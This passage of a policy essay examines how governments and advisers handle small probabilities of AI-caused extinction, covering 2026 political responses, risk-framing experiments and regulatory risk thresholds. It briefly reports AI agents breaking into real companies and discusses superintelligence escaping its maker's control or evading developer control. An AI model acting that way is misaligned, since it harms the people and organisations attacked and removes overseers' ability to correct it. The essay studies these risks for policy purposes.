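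Britain did less than Sunak's speech might have led people to expect. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced AI systems. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, reported that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Sanders repeated this in the US Senate.

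### Anthropic's delay and the speech of 2 December

On 30 November Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. In the passages quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he delays the training by at least six weeks and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) wrongly describes the delay as "halting development" of the company's most advanced models over fears that humans could lose control.

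Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to protect its models better against theft and make them behave more reliably. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety, held back the general release of some advanced models and continued smaller research projects. Sambad English reports in *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

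Outsiders can't easily confirm even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when it is ready. The announcement was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had told investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, about a delay of "more than a month". The critic still believes the company moved something, since a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences.

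Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his competitors. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators to be able to block either step. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build a better one, and Amodei suggests that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. He opposes letting a federal law override most stricter state laws, and thinks companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

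Two days after the essay, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". He said he was not an expert but listened to experts, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within a few decades (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). He also quoted Hubinger (Yeni Şafak, *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*). He plans to reintroduce the ban when the new Congress meets in January.

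The range Sanders used, Hinton's 10% to 20% over 30 years, implies a lower annual risk than the 10% within a decade that Hinton called "not unreasonable" in September. The range is equivalent to 0.35% to 0.74% a year, compared with about 1.05% a year for 10% over ten years. Sanders didn't mention forecasters with much lower estimates, such as the superforecasters, so his audience couldn't tell how far apart the experts are.

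Sanders admitted that AI might develop safely without new laws, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (also quoted in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*). The remark resembles Price's "Big bang, low bar", and it is a good answer to someone who demands proof. But it assumes that a ban is the safe choice. His opponents say the ban is also dangerous, because China might build superintelligence first.

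### Denying the risk or putting the race first

These responses fall into four kinds, though several politicians could belong to more than one.

| Response to the estimates | Clearest example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the risk or treating it as nil | Emil Michael's speech | He was in a dispute with the company whose staff gave the warning |
| Accepting the risk but putting the race with China first | Amodei's opposition to a pause | He is not an official, and a pause would cost his company money |
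| Accepting the risk and acting on it | Sunak's institute, and the Sanders and Casar bill | Sunak named no probability, and Sanders cited only high ones |
| Becoming alarmed after a dramatic event | The rush to respond to Coxon in Congress | AI agents had recently broken into real companies |

Trump's view is the hardest to determine. His reply in Dallas was a plain denial, but he immediately turned to the race against China, and he has kept to that theme. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He might say all of this whether he thought the chance of extinction was zero or thought it was 5% and feared China more.

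The race argument depends on the probability of extinction as much as the case for a ban does. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but raise the chance of China winning the race by ten percentage points. If an official thinks a Chinese victory would be a fiftieth as bad as extinction, the slowdown is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 2%. If they think it would be a fifth as bad, the chance must be above 20%. An official who has weighed the two dangers should therefore be able to say roughly what probability of extinction would change their mind, rather than refuse a slowdown at any probability.

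The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If superintelligence would escape its maker's control, an American victory would be no safer than a Chinese one, and the lead would only make the disaster happen sooner. Politicians who talk about the race rarely address this. They could reply that American companies would be more careful, which is plausible, but that helps only if the country is willing to use some of its lead to take precautions.

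An official who accepts the risk but fears China should be more willing to delay when America's lead is long, so how officials treat the lead is one of the better ways to tell whether they hold this position or deny the risk. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that if every American developer did the same, and a single legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half. Trump called a year "a lot" but still saw no reason to slow down. This is some evidence that he denies the risk, though he may think that no lead is ever safe.

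The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests asking whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Anyone who opposes a pause only because of China should say yes. Amodei has not given a clear answer, and he also objects that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. Nobody seems to have gotten an answer from Trump either. It would be strong evidence that he took the danger seriously if he proposed a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify. If he rejected such an offer from Xi, competition with China could no longer explain his position.

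Precautions that require little sacrifice are a less reliable test, because most of them also serve some other purpose. Protecting models from theft makes it harder for China to catch up, so it appeals equally to people who fear extinction and people who only want to win. The White House accord and the incident channel with China could be responses to the summer's hacking. Funding for research on controlling systems more capable than today's would be better evidence, because someone who believed people could never lose control of AI would have little reason to fund it.

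Trump's answer in Dallas, given as he was leaving for his plane, is so far the only direct evidence of what he thinks the chance is. It can't settle what he privately believes, because a president may deny a danger to reassure investors or to avoid looking eager for a deal before he meets Xi. Internal documents might help once historians can read them, particularly if they show that he asked his advisers for an estimate or rejected one they gave him.

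### How far the alarm followed the evidence

Members of Congress had access to worrying estimates long before September 2026. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the statement on extinction, so Coxon's claim that the people building AI feared it could kill everyone should not have surprised anyone. If a median estimate of 5% from thousands of researchers didn't move Congress but one resignation did, members were probably responding to how vivid the story was.

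Part of the change was reasonable. Coxon gave up valuable shares to speak, which made him more believable than an executive who signs a statement and goes back to work. The summer's breaches provided evidence about how AI agents behave, and gave anyone who had thought developers could easily contain their systems good reason to reconsider. Ten House members from both parties cited the breaches in September when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills. The latest AI Impacts survey, with its higher median of 10%, also appeared that month, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, long before the breaches.

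In a television interview in late 2025, Sanders mainly warned, by Bowden's account, that AI would put people out of work. By December 2026 he was calling the future of the human race his greatest concern. He had heard from more experts by then and had seen more go wrong, but voters had also become angrier about AI, and he quoted a poll in which 81% of them said Congress was doing too little. His speech therefore doesn't show whether he had revised his estimate of the probability or had noticed that the issue was becoming popular.

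The approaching elections make September's reactions even harder to interpret. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed out AI plans that month, and House Democrats gave up nothing in 2026 by promising to act in 2027. A vote in the new Congress would be better evidence, especially if it came after a few months without a new breach or resignation and was on a bill that would impose real costs on companies in the members' own states.

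## Whether presentation changes how a small probability is used

Hubinger put the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade at more than 10%. "About 1% a year" would have meant nearly the same thing, but an official might act on the 10% and ignore the 1%. Advisers who want officials to take a small probability seriously can change the time period or use a comparison, analogy or story, and researchers have tested several of these options.

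A message can make more people act without helping them take the probability into account. It corrects both rounding to zero and probability neglect only if readers then respond differently to a 3% risk than to a 0.03% risk. Most experiments measure only how many people act.

### Longer time periods

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so on almost any single trip a belt was uncomfortable and prevented no injury. But over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about 33%.

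The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime ones. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, while 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a law requiring belts or airbags, compared with 54% of the single-trip group. However, the single-trip group also read that wearing belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important", so the effect of the numbers can't be separated from the effect of these arguments.

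Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, turned the lifetime figures into television and radio announcements and tested them on 285 people in eight groups. In the group that got both versions, the share who later reported wearing belts more often was 29 percentage points higher than the share who reported wearing them less often. The gap was about 20 points for television alone and about 10 for radio alone, but it was also 14 points in a group that saw a drunk-driving film that never mentioned belts. Each group had only about 35 people, so a few answers could account for some of these differences. The researchers also observed whether participants wore belts. They saw a large increase but could not attribute it to any particular message.

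The flood experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues are better evidence, because everyone read the same text apart from the probability, and participants had a 1 in 100 chance of playing for real money. In one experiment, people decided 15 times whether to pay 450 talers, an invented currency, to insure a house against 45,000 talers of flood damage. Some read that the chance of a flood was 1% a year, and others that it was 26% over 30 years. The share who bought insurance was 15 points higher with the 30-year figure, and in two similar experiments it was 12 and 13 points higher. The effect did not fade over the 15 rounds. The increase was only 6 points among residents of flood-prone counties, but 72% of them bought insurance at the start even when shown the annual figure.

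The 30-year figure seems to have made people keener on insurance whether or not the policy was good value, so these results don't establish that it led to better decisions. When the premium equalled the expected loss, a cautious person had reason to buy and a risk-neutral person had no reason to prefer either choice. When the researchers charged nearly three times the expected loss, fewer people bought, but the 30-year figure still raised the share who bought by about 13 percentage points.

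A further experiment, with 2,303 people, varied the probability and the period separately. People responded to the probability: when the period was ten years, the share who bought was about 34 percentage points higher for an 87% chance of a flood than for a 1% chance. They responded much less to the period, and for probabilities below 50% they behaved much the same whether it was ten years or 200. Yet a 10% chance of a flood means an annual risk of about 1 in 95 over ten years, but about 1 in 1,900 over 200 years.

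An adviser can exploit this by lengthening the period until the probability looks big enough. Asteroids a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 700,000 years, which gives a 1.4% chance over 10,000 years. An official who reacted to the 1.4% as if it covered the next decade would overestimate the danger about a thousandfold. Very long periods also add little. Presenting a 1% annual chance of flooding as 5% over five years raised purchases by 14 points, and presenting it as 87% over 200 years raised them by 17, a difference too small to be reliable.

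People who are told a risk over a fixed period can also feel falsely safe once that period ends. Purchases dipped in round six among people who had read a five-year figure, and in round eleven among those who had read a ten-year one. Some seemed to think they were "in the clear", though the annual risk had not changed.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

A probability on its own gives a reader nothing to compare it with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether ordinary people could tell which chemical plants were safer. They told people how likely a serious accident was at a plant and compared this with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich information about context to tell which plants are safer. Their approach is a better test than counting how many people buy protection, because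 it measures whether readers can distinguish one small probability from another.

Kunreuther suggests explaining a 1-in-a-million risk by comparing it with the annual chance of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 6,000, and with the chance that lightning strikes your home on your birthday, less than 1 in a billion. The car accident death is about 170 times as likely as the risk being explained, and the lightning strike is less than a thousandth as likely. Readers need both comparisons to get a rough idea of how large the risk is.

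The most useful comparisons for an official are with other dangers the government could spend money on, over the same period. If the risk of a magnitude 7 volcanic eruption is 1 in 550 a year, the chance of one by 2050 is about 4%. At the average rate of impacts, the chance of a kilometre-sized asteroid hitting Earth by then is about 1 in 29,000. A 3% chance of extinction from AI would be close to the chance of the eruption and far above that of the asteroid impact.

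The comparison can still mislead if it covers only probability. An eruption is slightly more likely than extinction in this example, but it might kill a million people rather than everyone. Drivers also choose to drive and benefit from it, so accepting a 1 in 6,000 risk on the roads doesn't mean they should accept the same risk from a company's product.

### Frequencies, and the chance that nothing happens

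Kunreuther reports that people pay more attention to a risk of 10 in 1,000 than to one of 1 in 100. Perhaps they picture the ten. If so, they may also think 10 in 1,000 is worse than 2 in 100, which is twice as likely. An adviser who lists several dangers can avoid this by using the same denominator for all of them. "1 in X" figures are also awkward, because a larger X means a smaller risk. In the 2022 tournament's side survey, people's estimates of the probability of extinction differed enormously depending on whether they gave them as percentages or as odds. But they were producing their own numbers, and the format may matter much less to someone who is reading another person's 3% as "about 1 in 33".

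An adviser can also describe a 3% chance of disaster as a 97% chance that it does not happen. This wording could affect the decision, since people choose differently in the disease problem when they read about deaths instead of lives saved. However, the probabilities in that problem are much higher than 3%.

The same kind of change alters the advice that language models give. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. They asked seven models whether the person should go ahead, giving either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in fewer than 1%. Most often, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of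 failure.

Zhang and colleagues tested putting the probability into a standard form, which they call probability canonicalization. In a smaller test on three models, this cut how often the answer changed with the wording from 34% to 7%. An official who uses a model to assess a warning could try something similar by stating both a 3% chance that the disaster happens and a 97% chance that it doesn't. But the benefit at 3% is uncertain, because the lowest chance of failure in the study was 20%. At that level, the wording changed the models' risk ratings by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 points when the chance of failure was 80%.

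### Insurance and a plane that might crash

People who want governments to spend money on AI safety sometimes compare it to insurance. They argue that, just as a family insures its house against an unlikely fire, a government should pay for protection against a 3% chance of something far worse. The analogy is useful for showing that a precaution can be worth paying for even if the disaster never happens.

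The insurance analogy may not persuade people who see insurance as an investment that ought to pay something back. Kunreuther reports that of the 841,000 new flood policies Americans bought in 2001, only 49% were still in force after two years and 20% after eight. He thinks many people cancel because they feel they have wasted their premiums. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people prefer to insure against rare large losses, so it is hard to say how many officials would find the analogy natural.

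Insurance also differs from most precautions because it pays people after a loss and usually does nothing to prevent it, and nobody could collect on a policy against extinction. A closer parallel to an AI precaution is a mutual company formed by American textile mill owners, which insured only factories that had taken precautions against fire. They formed it after an insurer refused in 1835 to lower the premium of one owner, Zachariah Allen, for making his mill safer. Even this comparison can make an AI precaution look too good, because mill owners had far better evidence about what prevents fires than anyone has about what would prevent an AI catastrophe.

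Campaigners also ask whether anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Because people expect planes to be extremely safe, the question shows someone who thinks a 10% risk is "probably fine" that a risk can sound small and still be intolerable.

But the plane analogy does not help people distinguish between probabilities. Suppose a trip is worth $1,000 more to a traveller than staying at home. If the traveller values their life at $13 million, they should refuse to fly when the chance of a fatal crash is above 1 in 13,000. They should therefore refuse at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and an official who reasons from this analogy will want the same response to all three probabilities.

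The analogy also depends on the assumption that little is lost by refusing, which is the main point in dispute. A passenger who stays at home misses a trip, whereas a country that stops developing AI may give up medical advances and still face the danger if a rival carries on. Someone who thinks AI will save many lives could instead compare it to a heart operation with a 10% chance of killing a patient who would probably die within a year without it. That patient should accept. The two analogies lead to opposite answers at the same probability because they rest on different assumptions about what is lost by refusing.

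### Stories about the future

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes the development of superhuman AI month by month. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. A detailed story like this shows how a catastrophe could happen, which a percentage can't do, so it can help an official who dismisses extinction as too far-fetched to consider it possible.

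Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to come true, although it may make the story more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance of happening. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people to estimate the chance that three independent events would all happen. That chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the participants consistently kept their answer at or below their own estimate for that event. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined chance.

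A sceptic can make the reverse mistake by dismissing the whole danger because one step in a scenario is implausible. A scenario is only one route to a catastrophe, and the total probability includes all the others. An adviser who presents a scenario should say both how likely it is and how likely the catastrophe is by any route.

It is less clear whether a frightening story makes people ignore the probability of an outcome or judge the outcome less likely. Sunstein's account of probability neglect implies that readers will focus on the outcome and ignore the odds. But Slovic and colleagues cite a 1969 review of research on frightening messages, which suggested that people may find a consequence less likely the more terrible it is, and so be less persuaded. If that is right, a story about everyone dying could encourage an official to treat the chance as zero.

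Recent experiments show that stories can at least make a risk feel nearer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that uses facts about a person's life to begin a story about how a future event would affect them. The person then continues the story for several minutes, while the system suggests phrases. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, used a story about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. The other, with 894 participants, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same broad subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

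| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Medical training cuts | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

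Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that making a consequence feel close does not necessarily change what people think the government should do. Support rose much more for satellite security than for science funding, where people who already knew the subject hardly changed their views. The researchers expected this difference because people are less divided on satellite security, but they also changed the policy questions between the experiments. Their analysis suggests that feeling that a consequence was close increased support, but they do not claim to have shown this because they could not assign that feeling at random.

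Neither experiment varied how likely the event was, which is a more serious limitation for small probabilities. Participants imagined their lives as if the event had already happened, so the story would have been the same at 1% as at 90%. If support rises by half a standard deviation whatever the odds, the method creates the reaction that Sunstein warns about. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a low probability and others a high one before they write.

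None of the experiments on time periods, comparisons or stories gave legislators or officials a numerical probability of catastrophe, and none varied how a warning about AI described the danger. Officials can reasonably be expected to show some of the same effects, because they often share the public's errors, but the effects could be quite different in size. The flood-plain residents responded less than half as strongly as other participants to the 30-year figure, and officials who work on a danger every day may have equally settled views.

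### One forecast in five forms

Suppose an adviser has to report a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction in the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050. The table gives five ways to state it. The entries on what readers would notice or miss are partly guesses, since researchers have tested some of these forms only on other dangers.

| Form | What a reader may notice | What a reader may miss |
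|---|---|---|
| A 3% chance by 2050 | The number is small | Whether 3% is high for a danger of this kind |
| 30 chances in 1,000 by 2050 | The 30 bad outcomes | The 970 other outcomes |
| About 1 chance in 790 each year until 2050 | Next year will almost certainly be safe | How the risk builds up over 24 years |
| A 97% chance that it does not happen by 2050 | Survival is very likely | The remaining 3% is an enormous risk for everyone alive |
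| Each year until 2050, over seven times an American's chance of dying in a car accident | The risk is greater than a familiar one | A car accident kills a few people, and extinction kills everyone at once |

The percentage, the 30 in 1,000 and the 97% all express the same forecast. The two annual forms also assume that the risk is equal every year, which makes it 0.127% a year, or about 1 in 790. That is 7.6 times the 1-in-6,000 risk from cars. If the forecaster expects most of the danger to come in the 2040s, the adviser should say so or leave out the annual figures.

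An official who reads all five forms still doesn't know whether 3% is high enough to justify a particular policy. The adviser can add the break-even probability, for example by writing that the chance of extinction is 3% and that a $10 billion research programme would be worth its cost if the chance were anything above 1 in 43,000.

### Whether choosing the alarming form is manipulation

Kunreuther recommends telling homeowners that the chance of a severe earthquake is greater than 1 in 5 over 25 years, instead of 1 in 100 each year, because they are then far more likely to take the risk seriously. He also suggests describing the worst case before giving its likelihood. Someone might object that using the 25-year figure is manipulation, because it gives homeowners no information that the annual figure didn't already imply, and the adviser chooses it for its effect.

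No way of presenting a small probability is neutral. An adviser has to give a homeowner some figure, and giving the annual probability of a disaster influences the homeowner towards doing nothing. But an accurate figure can still be chosen unfairly. An adviser who gave the probability of an asteroid impact over 10,000 years in order to frighten people would be misleading them, even though the number was correct.

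A better defence is that some ways of stating a risk suit the decision better than others. People usually own a house for years, so the risk over that whole period is more useful than the risk for one year when they decide whether to strengthen it. Similarly, Slovic and colleagues point out that a driver thinking about one trip and a safety official thinking about the whole country may both be reasonable. The driver could reasonably call a 1-in-3.5-million risk of death on a single trip negligible, but the official could not, because Americans made about 163 billion person-trips by car a year and that risk meant roughly 47,000 deaths.

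Showing people two presentations of the same risk together can help reveal whether one of them informs people or merely pushes them. Chaudhry and colleagues did this with residents of flood-prone counties. Averaged over all the rounds, insurance purchases were about 5 points higher with the 30-year figure alone than with the annual figure alone, and 3 points higher with both figures. More than half of the effect therefore remained when people saw both, which suggests that most of the people it moved found the longer period relevant and had not simply mistaken the 30-year figure of 26% for the annual risk. The difference is small, though, and a large number may attract attention even beside a smaller one.

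An adviser should also describe the dangers of a precaution in the same form as the danger it is meant to prevent. Giving the risk of extinction from AI over 24 years, but the risk of losing the race with China over one year, biases the official towards a slowdown, and swapping the periods biases the official towards carrying on. Using the same period for both doesn't remove the influence of presentation, but it prevents the adviser from using that influence to decide the question for the official.

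## Rules that fix in advance how much risk is too much

If the wording of a warning can change how an official responds, one remedy is to decide the response in advance. A government could commit to strengthening any dam with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. A minister who later reads that a dam's chance is 1 in 5,000 doesn't have to judge whether that is a lot. The rule would also make it harder to leave the problem to a successor, because refusing to pay for the work would mean openly breaking it. Asteroid astronomers use a threshold of a 1% chance of impact for notifying the United Nations. Regulators of several dangerous industries also set thresholds in advance.

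A fixed limit doesn't improve the risk estimate, and it gives anyone whose project is close to the limit a reason to look for assumptions that put the estimate just below it.

### Limits for factories, reactors, aircraft and dikes

| Danger | Upper limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker dies because of the job | 1 in 1,000 a year | UK Health and Safety Executive |
| A member of the public dies because of a nearby industrial site | 1 in 10,000 a year | UK Health and Safety Executive |
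| Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (a target) |
| A system failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | American and European aviation regulators |
| A person living behind a dike dies in a flood | 1 in 100,000 a year | Dutch law since 2017 |

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first set limits on tolerable risk for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries. An operator must reduce any risk above an upper limit, almost regardless of cost. HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable if it falls below a much lower limit,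 a 1 in 1,000,000 annual chance of death. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of major hazardous sites, explains what "grossly" means. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and multiplies that by a factor that rises from 1 to perhaps 10 as the risk approaches the upper limit. At a factor of 10, an operator must adopt a measure that prevents one expected death if it costs less than £16.5 million. The break-even probability is then a tenth of what an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would give. The broadly acceptable region resembles the de minimis rule that philosophers debate, but is milder because operators must still follow good practice and consider cheap, obvious improvements.

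Regulators derived the aviation limit from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing 1 in 10 million by 100 gives a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure, so the limit does not describe the whole risk of flying.

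Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry misuses HSE's targets. One easy mistake would be to compare the risk from each of a site's 20 possible accidents with a limit meant for the whole site. Every accident could pass even if the total risk was almost 20 times the limit.

The Dutch rules grew out of a 1953 storm surge that killed more than 1,800 people. The current standards limit each dike's annual chance of failure, from about 1 in 300 where a flood would do little harm to 1 in 100,000 or less where it would be disastrous. The government has until 2050 to bring every dike up to these standards, so the law commits ministers to pay for work that will finish after most of them have left office.

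### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people could die in a single accident. Regulators can add a limit on large accidents by drawing a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the annual frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. On both axes, each step is ten times the last. A site is too dangerous under this rule if its own curve of F against N rises above the line at any point.

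HSE has published only one point on such a line: an accident killing 50 or more people should not happen more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE's circular extends this to other sizes with a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. For decades, Dutch authorities used a slope of −2 for hazardous sites, so an accident ten times as large had to be a hundred times as rare.

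| Deaths | British line (F = 0.01 / N) | Dutch line (F = 0.001 / N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The British line is roughly an expected-loss rule. Ten deaths once in 1,000 years and 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years both average one death per century. The Dutch line permits one-hundredth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 people as from accidents that kill ten. One argument for this is that a very large accident overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community. But a government that spends much more per death prevented on large accidents than on small ones will save fewer people overall. HSE notes that research has questioned this extra weight on large accidents, and tells its inspectors to go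 by expected deaths instead. It also doesn't force operators to reduce a risk that breaches only the line for large accidents.

### What a national risk register leaves out

Governments can't regulate a danger like a pandemic as they do a chemical plant, because it has no operator who needs a licence. Many keep a register that ranks national risks and use it to decide what to prepare for. The British register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and put its likelihood in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and over 25%. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster.

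The lowest band has no lower limit, so a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in 600 million chance get the same score. The score also depends on the period chosen. The 3% forecast for AI, spread evenly to 2100, comes to 0.21% over five years, just inside the second band. Over two years it comes to 0.08%, which would put it in the lowest band with the impact of a kilometre-sized asteroid, a far less likely event.

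For each risk, officials score only a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the disaster after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". This stops planners from preparing for absurd scenarios, but it can also leave out most of the expected loss. Suppose a new disease has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The rarer outcome accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected deaths, but planners who treat it as an unlikely extreme will never score it.

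The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the government's risk assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". It described the reasonable worst case as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. It cited the 2017 register, which put the death toll from an emerging infection, such as a new coronavirus, at up to 100. A speaker told the Lords that Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people by January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

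Before the coronavirus pandemic, planners expected an outbreak but underestimated its size. They had not rounded the probability to zero, since the 2017 register rated emerging infections four out of five for likelihood and the government had rehearsed an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2016. Their mistake resembled that of the New York homeowners who overestimated the chance of a flood but underestimated the damage. A biosecurity expert told the House of Lords committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions.

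The government has since corrected that error. The 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the highest impact score and a 5% to 25% likelihood, and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. But a high place in a register doesn't guarantee preparation. A pandemic was already a top-tier risk before Covid-19, and in November 2026 another Lords committee called national emergency planning "out of date, underfunded and untested" (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026).

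### Where AI appears in the registers

In 2023 the British register mentioned AI as a source of disinformation and a threat to economic competitiveness, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. Since July 2025 the government has classed AI as a chronic risk, which does damage gradually over many years, and has covered it in a separate analysis of 26 such risks. The July 2026 update added seven risks to the main register, including cyberattacks on water and police systems. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update describes AI as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

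Loss of control of an AI system is not in the main register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include it. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science department's own AI risk register covered such scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He gave no likelihood for them. The longer-term outlook in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) concentrates on the economy, jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

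The label "chronic" suits AI's effect on jobs, but an AI system that escaped human control could cause a sudden emergency, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method, without the likelihood bands, so a minister who consults the register can't compare the chance of losing control of AI with the chance of a pandemic or a national power cut.

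The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. They had to cover human extinction and give separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where they credibly could. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, produced by the research organisation RAND in 2024, examined AI, asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and supervolcanoes. RAND could give frequencies for asteroids and volcanoes, but it treated the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain.

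A 30-year period suits such dangers much better than Britain's two to five years. But the act does not set a level of risk at which the government must do more than plan, and it requires a new assessment only every ten years, a long gap given how quickly AI changes.

### Why AI rules use capabilities instead of probabilities

AI developers' safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has one threshold for models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon and a higher one for models that could help experts create a new kind. The frameworks seldom specify an acceptable probability of disaster.

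Laws mostly define the size of the harm, without setting a probability. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if the model contributes to it in certain ways, such as by evading its developer's control. HSE also chose 50 deaths for its limit on large accidents, but added a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 covers any risk that is "foreseeable and material", which leaves the developer to decide whether a 1 in 5,000 chance per year is enough. The main bills before Congress in 2026, which relied on audits or a ban, also set no probability.

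Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test for capabilities. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps novices plan an experiment, but the chance that somebody kills thousands also depends on how many people want to, what else they need and whether the police catch them. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to use directly. Companies may also be reluctant to publish a risk figure because a plaintiff could quote it in court.

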